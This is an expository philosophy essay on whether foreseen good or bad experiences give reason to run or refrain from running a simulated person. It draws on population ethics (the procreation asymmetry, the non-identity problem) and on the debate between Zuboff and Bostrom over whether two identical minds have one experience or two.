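# The moral weight of creating simulated experiences known in advance to be good or bad

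## The question and the cases it covers

A simulated person is a person whose mental life, if there is one, comes from a computer program. The usual example is an emulation of a human brain. A scan records the parts of the brain and their connections, and software calculates what those parts would do. Nobody can yet do this with a human brain. Philosophers discuss simulated persons anyway, because the people running the program could know things about a life in advance that no parent has ever known. They might know whether its experiences will be good or bad, or even know every moment of it and be able to run it again. The moral question is whether this knowledge gives them a reason to run the program or a reason not to.

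This question draws on two older debates. In population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with creating people, philosophers have asked since the 1960s whether a foreseen miserable life is a reason against creating someone, and whether a foreseen happy life is a reason in favour. Philosophers of mind have asked since the 1970s whether two identical minds have one experience or two. *Computer consciousness and ethics*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, connects the two subjects. It asks whether it would be permissible to create conscious minds on a computer and whether the answer depends on how well those minds fare, but sets both questions aside.

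### Alice

Alice is a simulated person. Her program models a human brain and a world around it, with other people and things to do. Once the program starts, it takes no input from outside, which makes it a closed simulation. A run is one execution of the program from a given starting state with given inputs. In one version of Alice's world, her run is worth +10 to her, and in another, −10. The numbers have no unit, and zero would mean a run that is neither good nor bad for her.

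The name Alice and much of the set-up come from *Replication Ethics* (2019), in which the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether living one life many times is worth more than living it once. Kent's Alice is a dying woman of 21 who continues her life as an emulation, but the Alice in these examples has no earlier life, so her first run creates her. In both versions nobody watches her, and nothing she does has any effect outside the computer. This excludes the usual side reasons for running a simulation, such as research or entertainment, and leaves only what the life is worth to the person living it.

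Kent anticipates the objection that a life alone inside a machine would be wretched, and so gives Alice surroundings in which she seems to deal with many other people. Some readers may doubt that a program could produce convincing company without simulating more minds, or may think that a life so thoroughly deceived has no value. For them, Kent suggests replacing Alice with a whole interacting community and letting "Alice" stand for all of its members.

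### Determinism and random seeds

A program is deterministic when its present state and its inputs fix its next state. Write $s_t$ for the complete state of Alice and her world at step $t$, and $F$ for the rule that the program applies. Since a closed simulation takes no inputs after the start,

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_n = F^n(s_0),$$

where $F^n$ means applying the rule $n$ times. Start again from the same $s_0$ and the program will pass through the same states in the same order, down to the last one.

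Chance events inside Alice's world need not prevent this. She may toss a coin, or the model of her brain may need some random noise. Programs usually get their randomness from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no obvious pattern. *Using the seed*, a page from a University of Vermont programming textbook, shows that setting the seed to 42 gives roughly 0.639, 0.025 and 0.275 as the first three numbers, and that resetting it to 42 gives the same three again. So if Alice's operator reuses the seed, her coin lands the same way every time. Kent gets this result by generating one random string beforehand and using it for every emulation.

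Repeating a run exactly takes some care in practice. According to Python's documentation, a sequence is guaranteed to be repeatable only when the program is not running several threads (strands of work carried out side by side), and most of the algorithms may change between versions of the language. Alice's operator would have to keep the same seed, software and order of operations.

Whether a program is deterministic is a separate question from whether anyone knows enough to predict its outcome. The starting state can determine what Alice will feel in ten years even if nobody knows what that is. An operator could also be fairly sure that a run with real randomness would go badly, if every possible course of events left Alice with the same painful, untreated illness.

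### Four cases and three questions

The operator can be in any of four positions when she reaches for the start key.

| Case | What the operator knows | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| First run, predicted in outline | That the run will be worth +10, or that it will be worth −10, but none of the detailed states | Calculates Alice's states for the first time |
| First run, predicted in detail | Every state Alice will pass through | Calculates those states in what the operator regards as Alice's first run |
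| Recomputation | How the earlier run went | Calculates every state again, each from the one before |
| Playback | How the earlier run went | Loads the stored states in order and calculates nothing |

An operator can make a prediction in outline by ordinary means. She may have seen a hundred other simulated people go through similar worlds, or she may have read the scenario. Prediction in detail is stranger, because the obvious way to find out what state Alice will be in at step 1,000 is to start from $s_0$ and apply $F$ a thousand times, which is the same computation as running the simulation.

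Recomputation and playback are both replays, meaning repetitions of a sequence of mental states that a computer has already produced. Suppose the operator saved every state to disk during the first run. She can recompute Alice's life by resetting the program to $s_0$ and applying the rule again, or play it back by copying $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and so on from the disk into memory. The memory holds the same series of patterns either way, but in a playback each state comes from the disk rather than from the state before it. Changing $s_1$ during a playback would therefore have no effect on $s_2$, although the same change during a recomputation could alter the course of Alice's life. Philosophers disagree about whether a series of states without those dependencies can be an experience.

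The question is whether the foreseen value of a run gives the operator a reason to start it or to refrain. It arises even when she knows only whether that value is positive or negative. Someone might think that +10 favours running Alice as strongly as −10 counts against it, or that only the −10 matters.

A separate question is whether predicting an experience in detail already creates it. An operator who works out every state of the −10 life, meaning to spare Alice from it, may put her through it in the process. In the physicist Anthony Aguirre's parable *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a djinn simulates an enemy to make him suffer, and keeps finding neater ways to do the mathematics. Eventually it can calculate the enemy's state at any moment without calculating the moments between, and it no longer knows which step is supposed to create the suffering. Then it idly imagines slightly different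 mathematics, in which the man is extremely happy, and is appalled that it may have done him a huge favour.

Another question is what a replay adds. Alice's −10 run is over. If the operator recomputes it, does the total become −20 or stay at −10? The same question applies to a playback, and the answer may be different.

A person can answer these questions in almost any combination. She might hold that the badness of a life is a strong reason not to run it the first time, but that repeating it adds nothing. On that view, replaying Alice's worst day for a century would do no further harm. The answers do interact if predicting an experience in detail creates it, because the "first run" that follows is then a recomputation, and whatever holds for replays holds for that run too.

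### Valence and moral patients

The +10 and −10 stand for valence, which is how good or bad an experience is for the one who has it. Toothache is negative and relief from it is positive. Using a single figure for a whole run is a simplification, since even a good life includes some bad experiences, and Kent concedes that nobody really knows what such quantities are or how to compare them between different agents. Most of the arguments depend only on the sign and on whether two runs contain more of the same thing than one.

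A moral patient is a being whose welfare counts morally for its own sake. Most people would count dogs as moral patients, but not rocks. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the phrase "moral status". In *Reality+*, he imagines an intelligence agency that builds simulated humans with complete simulated brains and tortures them to learn how people react to torture. He thinks the natural reaction is that the morality of the project depends entirely on the simulated humans' mental lives. The project is horrific if they are conscious and suffer, but it may be acceptable if they are not conscious.

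Chalmers holds that any capacity for consciousness gives a being at least some moral status. Peter Singer requires the capacity to suffer or enjoy. Chalmers objects with the example of a creature that has a rich conscious life but no pleasure or pain, and says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. If Alice is conscious at all, her experiences feel good or bad to her, so she has moral status on both views.

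### Could Alice be conscious?

Computationalism, which many writers call computational functionalism, is the view that running the right computation is enough for conscious experience. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes it as the dominant framework of recent decades and reports that a rival, biological naturalism, is now gaining ground. Biological naturalists tie consciousness to the kind of living system a brain is.

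The main reason to think Alice could be conscious is that her program could have the same functional organisation as a brain. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defines functional organisation by the number of components, the states each component can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on any inputs. Systems with the same organisation can be made of different materials, such as neurons or, in principle, silicon chips. Chalmers argues that two systems with the same organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences.

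Chalmers asks the reader to imagine replacing a person's neurons with chips one at a time. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Suppose the all-silicon system at the end feels nothing. Experience may have vanished suddenly when a single neuron was replaced, which would require a sharper break in the laws of nature than any we know of. Or it may have faded gradually. Halfway through, the person might sit at a basketball game and describe the players' uniforms as bright red while experiencing a tepid pink. He would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he felt. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that experience would survive the replacement. He says this is a plausibility argument, not conclusive proof.

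In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth gathers several replies to the argument. One, from the philosopher Ned Block, is that the argument begs the question. If the material matters, then the person's experience does change as the chips go in, and he need not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Other critics doubt that the chips could do everything neurons do. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by drifting freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from damaging by-products of their own metabolism. If the chips cannot match all this, the person's behaviour will change as they go in, and there is much less reason to say that his experience stays the same. Mogensen's reply,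 in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, appeals in part to vagueness in consciousness.

The nitric oxide objection is stronger against chips in a skull than against Alice, whose program could in principle calculate the drift of every molecule, though this would take an enormous amount of computation. Seth would answer that a digital calculation of a continuous process is generally only approximate. Block's reply is harder to rebut, because no observation of the person's behaviour could be evidence against it.

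There are also positive reasons to doubt that a simulated brain would be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) includes, among other theories of consciousness, John Searle's view that consciousness is a feature of the brain in the way that digestion is a feature of the stomach. A simulated stomach does not digest food, which suggests that a simulated brain would not be conscious. Seth holds that only living systems are conscious, though he allows that life need not be carbon-based. Chalmers replies in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that simulation preserves some properties but not others. A simulated computer is a computer, for example, although a simulated rainstorm is not wet. The objection therefore depends on which kind of property consciousness is, and the neuron argument is his reason for thinking that simulation preserves it.

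Kanai and Ma (2026) conclude in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal and computational organisation, then a simulation that really has that organisation is conscious, and anyone who denies this must explain what is missing. Proponents of integrated information theory have an explanation, because they think consciousness depends on the cause-and-effect structure of the physical hardware. Kanai and Ma cite an argument by Findlay and colleagues that, if this theory is right, an ordinary computer could reproduce everything another system does without sharing its experience. An Alice run on such a computer would then not feel what the brain she copies would feel, however good the program.

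This dispute is open. Unless noted otherwise, the arguments that follow assume that simulated persons can be conscious. Kent makes the same assumption because, if emulations are not conscious, they presumably have no ethical weight and there is little left to discuss. The assumption covers Alice's first run but leaves open whether she is conscious during playback, because a computationalist can deny that loading stored states is running a computation.

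### Foreseeing the pain

An outcome does not seem to weigh less because it is known in advance, though one might feel that it is already accounted for. A surgeon about to operate without anaesthetic knows that the patient will be in agony, and with enough experience she may know which cut will be the worst. Her knowledge does not make the pain milder, and nobody thinks the pain counts for less because she saw it coming. If anything, she has more to answer for, because she cannot plead surprise and has every reason to look for the anaesthetic. An operator who knows that Alice's run will be worth −10 seems to be in much the same position.

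The comparison with the surgeon fails in two ways. Imagining the operation, however vividly, does not hurt the patient, but a complete prediction of Alice might consist of the same calculations as her run. The patient also exists whatever the surgeon decides, so the decision can leave him better or worse off, whereas Alice does not exist before her first run. If the operator leaves the machine off, nobody misses the +10 or escapes the −10.

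## Lives foreseen to be good or bad: population ethics from 1967

Philosophers first discussed this puzzle in relation to having children. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on happiness, and a common objection in the 1960s was that they must therefore want people to have as many children as possible, so long as each child would be more happy than miserable. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) argued that this objection is mistaken. He set aside reasons that depend on benefits to other people, such as having a son who would bring peace to the world, and asked whether the child's own happiness is a reason to have him. The operator faces the same question about Alice, whose life affects nobody outside the computer.

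### Making people happy

Narveson takes the utilitarian aim that everyone should be as happy as possible to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. A childless couple do not fall short of this aim, because they have no child who could have been happier.

He illustrates the mistake with an imaginary country, Fervia. The king announces that the happiness of the Fervians is about to rise sharply, because a city of very happy Martians will soon join the country. The average rises because it now includes the Martians, but no Fervian gains anything. The birth of a happy child changes the average in the same way. If ten people each have a happiness of 1 and an eleventh arrives with 2, the average goes from 1 to 12/11, or about 1.09, but the original ten are as happy as before. Narveson argues that being born doesn't make the child happier either, since the child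 has no earlier or alternative state to compare with this one.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had written that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings. Narveson thought this preference was a matter of taste, with no moral argument behind it. He pointed out that people ought to keep their promises, but nobody thinks they ought to make as many promises as possible so as to have more to keep. In 1973 he wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people," which Pummer quotes in *Adding Happy People*.

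He thought it was wrong to create people who would be miserable. Suppose a couple know that any child of theirs would have a painful hereditary disease all his life. If they have the child, he will suffer when they could have prevented it, so they have broken a duty. If they do not, nobody exists towards whom they could have broken it. A duty to make people happy works the same way, because a person can break it only if someone exists who is less happy than he might have been. So a couple who decline to have a happy child do nothing wrong.

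### The asymmetry and its rivals

Narveson had thus defended two claims, that we have a reason not to create a life we foresee will be bad, and that foreseeing a good life gives us no reason to create it. McMahan (1981) named this pair "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory*, and the name is still used.

The asymmetry and its two main rivals can each be written as a rule. Let $v$ be what Alice's life is worth to her, and let $R(v)$ be the strength of the reason her own welfare gives the operator to start the run. A negative $R(v)$ is a reason not to start it.

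On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, $W = \sum_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the value of person $i$'s life. Starting Alice's run changes $W$ by $v$, so $R(v) = v$. On the asymmetry, $R(v) = \min(v, 0)$, which equals $v$ when $v$ is negative and zero otherwise. On a third view, creating someone can never benefit or harm them, and only benefits and harms to people count, so $R(v) = 0$ for every $v$.

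| View | Rule | Alice at +10 | Alice at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | $R(v) = v$ | A reason of 10 to start | A reason of 10 to refrain |
| The asymmetry | $R(v) = \min(v, 0)$ | No reason either way | A reason of 10 to refrain |
| Creation never benefits or harms | $R(v) = 0$ | No reason either way | No reason either way |

The bottom right-hand cell is the hardest to accept. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a woman who knows that any child she has will be so ill that his life will be worse than nothing. He will never develop, he will die within a few years, and nobody will be able to relieve his pain completely. Parfit calls this the Wretched Child and thinks it clearly wrong to conceive him, mainly because his life would be so appalling. If creating someone can never harm them, we cannot give that explanation. There would be no objection on Alice's behalf to starting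 her −10 run, but a moment later the operator would have the ordinary duty to help a person in pain.

The usual argument that creating someone can never benefit or harm her is that to benefit someone is to leave her better off than she would otherwise have been, and Alice would not otherwise have existed. Parfit replies that starting to exist can be good for a person without being better for him than the alternative. If a man with a life worth living was rescued from death just after his life began, and the rescue benefited him, it is odd to insist that the start of his life did not. Parfit claims only that it is defensible to believe that starting to exist can benefit someone.

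If creation does benefit Alice, her operator may deserve credit for only part of the +10, having neither written the program nor generated the electricity. The philosopher L. W. Sumner had made a similar suggestion about conception. He compared it to one vote in an election won with exactly the hundred votes it needed, and thought each voter contributed a hundredth of the victory. McMahan objected that taking away one vote does not leave 99 per cent of a victory. If the operator does not press the start key, Alice has no life at all, so by McMahan's reasoning pressing it is worth the full +10 or −10 to her.

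That leads towards the total view, which has a well-known problem. Ten billion people at +100 have a total welfare of one trillion. Eleven trillion people at +0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1.1 trillion, so the total view counts the larger population as better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. He thought nobody could face such a choice in practice, since no finite stock of resources would give the larger population the greater total, but he still counted it as a test of the principle. Some philosophers accept similarly demanding results. Pummer argues that people have strong reason to settle other planets and bring about trillions of happy lives, about as strong as the reason they would have to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

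Many people like the asymmetry because it implies that creating the Wretched Child is wrong while avoiding a duty to fill the galaxy. But it has no obvious rationale. If Alice's −10 counts against the run because it would be bad for her, then her +10 ought to count in favour because it would be good for her.

### The non-identity problem

McMahan suspected that Narveson was relying on the idea that a wrong act must have a complainant, someone for whom it is worse. This gives the asymmetry if creating someone can harm them. A miserable child can complain of having been created, but if the parents don't create a happy child, there is nobody to complain. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, argued similarly that creating a miserable person is wrong because there will then be real misery for an actual person. He accused his opponents of regretting that some happiness lacks a person.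 McMahan answered that anyone who applauds the decision not to have a miserable child is likewise pleased that some misery lacks a person.

An example of Parfit's poses a worse difficulty for the complainant idea. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and given that child a better start. Most people think it would have been better to wait. But her decision was not worse for the child she had, because he would otherwise never have existed. Parfit calls the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with such choices the non-identity problem.

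An appeal to the child's rights does not seem to solve the problem. Parfit recalls a British politician who welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a middle-aged man who replied angrily in a letter to *The Times*. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit says that if the man had a right to a better start, he could waive it, and the right would then no longer make his mother's act wrong. Parfit proposes instead that, where the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Under this principle, an outcome can be bad even if nobody is worse off than he would otherwise have been.

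Narveson tried to accommodate such cases in a later essay by adding a proviso. People may decide for themselves whether to have a child, but if they can choose which child to have, they should have the happier one. McMahan found nothing in Narveson's theory to support the proviso, since a couple who ignore it make nobody worse off.

The formula has the same problem. If one simulated person would have a life worth +10 and another a life worth +30, then $\min(10, 0) = \min(30, 0) = 0$, and the operator has no reason to prefer either. If we add Parfit's claim about equal numbers, she may leave the machine off or start the +30 life, but it would be bad to start the +10 life when she could have started the other. This is odd because she is open to criticism for creating a life worth living but not for creating no one.

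### Frick's conditional reasons

Johann Frick offers a rationale for the asymmetry in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), which *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes as widely regarded as the best existing defence. Frick's proposal is that the reason to make people's lives go well is conditional on their existing. What the operator has reason to bring about is a whole conditional:

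$$\text{if Alice exists, then her life goes well.}$$

The operator can make this true either by creating Alice and giving her a good life or by creating nobody. She makes it false only by creating Alice and giving her a bad life. If she knows the run will be worth −10, she can comply only by creating nobody, so she has a reason not to start it. If she knows it will be worth +10, she complies whether she starts it or not.

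Promises have the same structure. A person has a reason to keep any promise she makes, and therefore a reason not to make one she knows she will break, but no reason to make promises just so that she can keep them. Narveson used this comparison, and much the same logic, in 1967. Frick adds the claim that the reasons have this structure because people should confer well-being for the sake of those who have it, and should not treat it as a quantity to increase by producing more people to contain it.

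Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise Frick's account but consider it more plausible than earlier ones. Aaron (2022) disputes the comparisons with promising and similar cases, and denies that acting for people's sake has the consequence Frick needs. Parfit's point about rescue illustrates the worry. If the start of a good life is good for Alice, an operator who starts the run seems able to do it for Alice's sake, and it takes further argument to show that the operator has no reason to. *Against Conditional Beneficence* adds that Frick uses the term "state-regarding reasons" in two senses and shifts between them.

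*A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron 2023) offers a single explanation for both the asymmetry and the judgement that the 14-year-old should wait.

### Creating a life at risk

Parents do not know how a child's life will go. Suppose a life has a 90% chance of being worth +50 and a 10% chance of being worth −100. On the total view its expected value is

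$$0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times (-100) = 45 - 10 = +35,$$

which is a good reason to create it. If only the bad outcome counts, as the asymmetry seems to require, the sum becomes

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -10.$$

Now there is a reason against creation and none in its favour. Any child might have a wretched life, so this way of calculating seems to forbid nearly all procreation. Some philosophers, called antinatalists, accept that conclusion and hold that it is wrong to bring human beings into existence. Magnusson (2022) discusses the versions of this view that start from risk in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism*. Hayry (2022), in *If You Must Give Them a Gift*, allows people to have children in the light of their own values if they think that a very low quality of life cannot reasonably be expected or that the risk is worth taking.

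One way to avoid the antinatalist result is to take the expected value first and then apply the asymmetry. This gives $\min(35, 0) = 0$, so the parents may choose either way. Frick's conditional could also be read this way, if a creator owes anyone she creates a good prospect. But suppose the operator starts 10,000 such lives, each of a different person. Each start is permissible when considered alone, but she can be nearly certain that about 1,000 of these people will have lives worth −100. If she applies the asymmetry to that outcome, she has a reason of about 100,000 against the whole project. The verdict should not depend on whether she considers the lives singly or together.

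Pummer takes a different route in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, though he rejects the asymmetry in *Adding Happy People*. He distinguishes reasons that can require an act from reasons that can only permit it. The suffering in a future life is a requiring reason not to create that life. The happiness is never a requiring reason to create it, but it is a permitting reason, which can make creation acceptable despite the suffering. In the example, the expected permitting reason is 45 and the expected requiring reason is 10. If the two kinds of reason count equally, unit for unit, the parents may either have the child or decline.

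This allows ordinary procreation, in line with common sense, and it gives the same answer for 10,000 lives as for one, provided that permitting reasons add up across people. But if they do add up, the happiness of 9,000 people would help to justify creating 1,000 others whose lives are terrible.

A milder asymmetry gives good lives some weight, but less than bad lives. If each unit of misery counts $k$ times as much as a unit of happiness, the example is worth $45 - 10k$, which is positive when $k$ is below 4.5. This view allows most procreation, but it also implies that the operator has a reason to start Alice's +10 run, which defenders of the full asymmetry deny.

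Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, takes a more general approach, proposing principles that reduce any choice under uncertainty to choices without uncertainty, and choices involving many people to cases involving one person. Someone who accepts such principles must derive her rule for risk from her views about the simpler cases.

### What the operator can do that parents cannot

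An operator who knows how each run will go does not need a rule for risk. Out of ten possible runs with the odds above, she can start the nine worth +50 and not the tenth. This raises the average value per candidate from 35 to 45 on the total view, and from −10 to zero on the asymmetry. The antinatalist argument from risk does not apply to her unless she can only identify the good runs by running the bad ones, which may be the case when the prediction has to be detailed.

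The operator can also choose Alice's starting state, which changes the non-identity problem. Parfit notes that the problem arises from superficial facts about human reproduction. If parents wait even a month to improve a child's prospects, they get a different child. *Possible People* makes the related point that one way of coming into existence is rarely better for a person than another, because changing the conditions of someone's creation usually changes who comes to exist. With simulated people, this need not be rare. The operator can keep the starting state of Alice's brain unchanged and change only the world around her. The same Alice would then plausibly exist in either world, in which case choosing the −10 world over the +10 world is straightforwardly worse for her. If the operator changes the brain instead, she may be choosing between two people, and the non-identity problem arises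 again.

Finally, she can stop. Suppose Alice's life would consist of a long good stretch worth +25 and then a final illness worth −15, for a total of +10. If the operator stops the run just before the illness, Alice's life is worth +25. More generally, let $u_k$ be the value to Alice of stage $k$ of her life. After stage $t$, continuing is good for her overall only if

$$\sum_{k > t} u_k > 0.$$

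A bad stretch in the middle of a life can therefore be worth going through. If the stages of Alice's life are worth +5, −15 and +20, her whole life is worth +10, compared with +5 if it ends before the bad stage.

The ability to stop a simulation also shows how much weight the asymmetry gives to the moment of creation. Before the first step, the +10 that lies ahead of Alice is no reason to start her run. A thousandth of a second later she exists, and practically the same +10 is a reason not to switch her off. Defenders can reply that we should expect this if well-being matters for the sake of people who exist. But it is hard to believe that so much depends on a thousandth of a second, and Parfit's question about the man rescued just after his life began raises the same doubt.

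Stopping the simulation might wrong Alice even when it spares her pain. Parfit describes a dying man who has said his farewells, knows what lies ahead, and decides for himself that lingering on would be worse than death. Alice is enjoying her life and doesn't know she will become ill, and in a closed simulation the operator cannot ask her. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill a person without her consent, even for her own good, will want the operator to choose a different starting state rather than rely on stopping the simulation.

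Being able to stop a simulated life helps an operator less if she has no forecast. If she watches a risky life and ends it at the first clear sign of misery, she might limit the bad outcome to −5 instead of −100. The expected value on the total view then rises to 44.5. If only bad outcomes count, the expected value is −0.5, which is much better than −10 but still a reason against starting the life.

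### A good life with a foreseen agony in it

Suppose now that Alice's run contains +30 of happiness and one episode of agony worth −20. The total is +10, so on the total view her life is worth starting. Someone who accepts the asymmetry has to decide whether it applies to the whole life or to each part separately. If it applies to the whole life, the result is $\min(30 - 20, 0) = 0$, and the agony does not count against the run. If it applies to each part, the result is $\min(30, 0) + \min(-20, 0) = -20$, and starting the run is wrong. But nearly every human birth would then be wrong too, since nearly every life contains some suffering.

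Parfit came to this problem by considering whole populations. Suffering plausibly never stops mattering, however much of it there already is. Parfit also considers the view that the value of extra happiness has an upper limit, which a population of ten billion has already reached. If the badness of suffering has no limit but the value of happiness does, then a vast population of people with excellent lives, each including some intense suffering, could be worse than ten billion people living much as people do now. Parfit calls this the Ridiculous Conclusion. To escape it, he considers distinguishing compensated suffering, which occurs in a life worth living, from uncompensated suffering, which occurs in a life that is not. On this view, more compensated suffering is bad if it befalls someone who exists anyway, but not if it comes about only because there is an extra person with a life worth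 living. It would still have been better if that person's life had not contained the suffering.

On this account, Alice's agony is a reason to look for a starting state without it, but not a reason to leave the machine off. Pummer's distinction leads to a similar result. The −20 is a requiring reason against the run, and the +30 is a permitting reason that can outweigh it.

Both answers assume that Alice's happiness can make up for her pain because she experiences both. Parfit gives a reason to doubt this. He believes that a person's identity over time consists in connections between experiences, with no deeper fact, and that these connections weaken over the years. He therefore finds it plausible that somewhat greater benefits in adulthood cannot fully compensate for great burdens in childhood. If Alice's agony comes when she is six and most of her happiness after forty, the sum $30 - 20$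 may overstate how good her life is. A more radical view would treat her states at different times almost as if they belonged to different people, so nothing later could compensate her at all. Parfit calls both this view and its denial defensible.

The operator cannot defend Alice's agony in the way a doctor can defend the pain of surgery. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating*, discusses a doctor who cuts open a patient to remove a swollen appendix. The patient suffers while she recovers, but she would have been worse off without the operation. Alice's agony does not save her from anything worse, and without the run she would not exist. The operator might be able to say, if her forecast is good enough, that Alice will look back at the end and be glad to have lived, like the man who wrote to *The Times*. It is less clear whether that judgement should settle the matter, because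 Alice might give the opposite answer in the middle of the agony.

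## Whether two identical minds have one experience or two: Zuboff to Bostrom, 1978 to 2006

Suppose the operator and a colleague start Alice's −10 run at the same moment on separate computers, using the same starting state and the same seed. The two computers then pass through identical states in step. Alice's misery may happen twice, for a total of −20, or there may be a single stretch of misery, worth −10, going on in two places.

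The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, named the two positions. Duplication is the thesis that two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences, exactly alike, and Unification is the thesis that they have one experience between them. Neither thesis settles how many people there are. Bostrom allows that one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or that two people might literally share one. He defends Duplication, and the only explicit opinion he could find in print, Arnold Zuboff's, favored Unification.

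### Two brains on an operating table

Zuboff thought of his main example in 1961, soon after he and a school friend discussed a science-fiction story in which an infinite universe contains duplicates of everyone. He first published on the subject in 1978. In the version in *One Self* (Zuboff 1990), a mad scientist removes a reader's brain and lays it at one end of an operating table, with an exact duplicate at the other end. He feeds both brains the signals the reader's brain would have received anyway, so it seems to her that she is still reading. Most people would say there are now two experiences, just as there can be two ashtrays of the same design on one coffee table.

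The scientist then swaps a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other, so quickly that the brains' activity does not change. The reader seems to be wholly where she was. It would be odd to think that she has moved to the other end of the table along with a quarter of her brain, or that she is now a quarter someone else. The same reasoning applies as the scientist swaps the remaining quarters one by one. At the end, all the matter that was on the left is on the right, but the reader has apparently stayed put.

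Yet if the scientist had physically swapped the two brains, everyone would say that the reader had changed ends. The two procedures produce the same final arrangement and differ only in their history. Zuboff doubts that history alone could determine which end the reader is at. He concludes that there was only one experience and one subject, present at both ends from the start.

He compares an experience to a novel. A bookshop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has two books but only one novel and one Huck. Cutting both copies down the spine and exchanging their first halves would change the books without affecting the novel. If experiences work like this, running Alice on a second computer is like printing another copy of the novel, and doesn't create a second experience.

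Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout. At every moment, the matter at each end of the table supports one. There are two whether we say that the brains changed places or that they stayed put and exchanged all their parts. If two ships swapped planks until each had all of the other's timber, people might argue about which ship was which, but there would still be two ships.

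Zuboff can answer that experiences differ from ships. He accepts that the identity of a table or a brain can be partial or indeterminate, but he thinks an experience is either wholly mine or not mine at all. His argument depends on this premise, because otherwise there might be no fact about which end the reader is at. Parfit, who sees no deeper fact behind personal identity, would have no reason to accept the premise.

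Zuboff eventually went much further and claimed that all conscious beings are the same subject. One of his arguments is that the ordinary view makes a person's existence depend on luck, because one particular sperm out of about 200 million had to reach the egg, and the same had to happen for each of her ancestors. If any conscious being would have been her, her existence needed no luck. He compares her to a sleeper in a huge hotel who wakes and must guess whether the organisers woke everyone or only a tiny few chosen by chance. She should guess that they woke everyone. A critic can reply that the sleeper was already in her room, whereas nobody is waiting to be conceived. The argument also concerns only how many subjects there are, and a single subject might still have two identical pains.

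A simpler motive for Unification is the idea that minds are patterns, which can make it seem arbitrary to care how many machines contain the same pattern. Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* links Zuboff's view to functionalism, on which mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. But functionalism doesn't imply Unification. A pattern could determine the kind of experience without determining how many there are, just as two cooks who follow the same recipe make two cakes.

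### Copying a brain in pain

Bostrom's first argument for Duplication is moral. If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so there is no objection to doing it, at least if pain and pleasure are all that count. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be any less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else.

A defender of Unification can point out that our reactions to torture come from a world without exact copies. Two real victims always differ in some way, so their pains count separately under Unification. A real torturer could also never be sure that two copied brains would stay identical. Someone who makes a copy and lets it diverge adds a new life with new suffering, and under Unification she has the usual reasons not to do that.

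The defender can also explain why the operator and her colleague are both to blame for Alice's misery, even though each can truthfully say that it would have happened without her. They are like two assassins who shoot the same man at the same moment and together kill him, although either shot alone would have killed him. This explanation works less well if the colleague's run is already under way when the operator has to decide, because Alice is then suffering whatever the operator does. Unification implies that Alice's welfare gives the operator no reason to leave the second machine off, and many people will find that very hard to believe.

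There is also a question about the method, because the existence of a second pain isn't proved by its being convenient for morality. Bostrom answers that the question whether there is one experience or two might otherwise look merely verbal, and he suggests that it gets part of its content from what it implies for ethics and for evidence. The conclusion of his earlier draft makes the same point. But if Duplication partly means that the second pain is a reason not to make the copy, that reason can hardly be independent evidence for Duplication. Someone could also accept that there are two pains and deny that the second matters as much, which is a separate dispute about value.

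### An infinite universe

The next argument makes the moral problem much larger. On the standard Big Bang model with the simplest overall shape for space, a universe that is open or flat is infinite, and Bostrom reports that the data favour one of these. He adds that random local processes have some tiny chance of producing a human brain in any given state. If the chance is $p$ in each region of a certain size, and the regions are independent, then the probability that the state occurs in at least one of $N$ regions is

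$$1 - (1-p)^N,$$

which approaches 1 as $N$ grows, however small $p$ is. In an infinite universe, then, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere, whatever anyone does. On Unification, each kind of experience exists exactly once, so nobody can ever add a pain or a pleasure to the world. Bostrom thinks we should reject a view with this result.

Zuboff began from the same picture and found it comforting. If a meteorite kills someone halfway through reading a sentence, he says, her reading continues wherever in the universe a brain like hers finishes the sentence. By the same reasoning, the operator could not spare Alice her final illness by stopping her run just before it, because another copy somewhere goes on to have it.

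A defender of Unification can answer that the universe may be finite. But then we would need to know the size of the universe to know whether it is bad to burn someone's hand, which is hard to believe.

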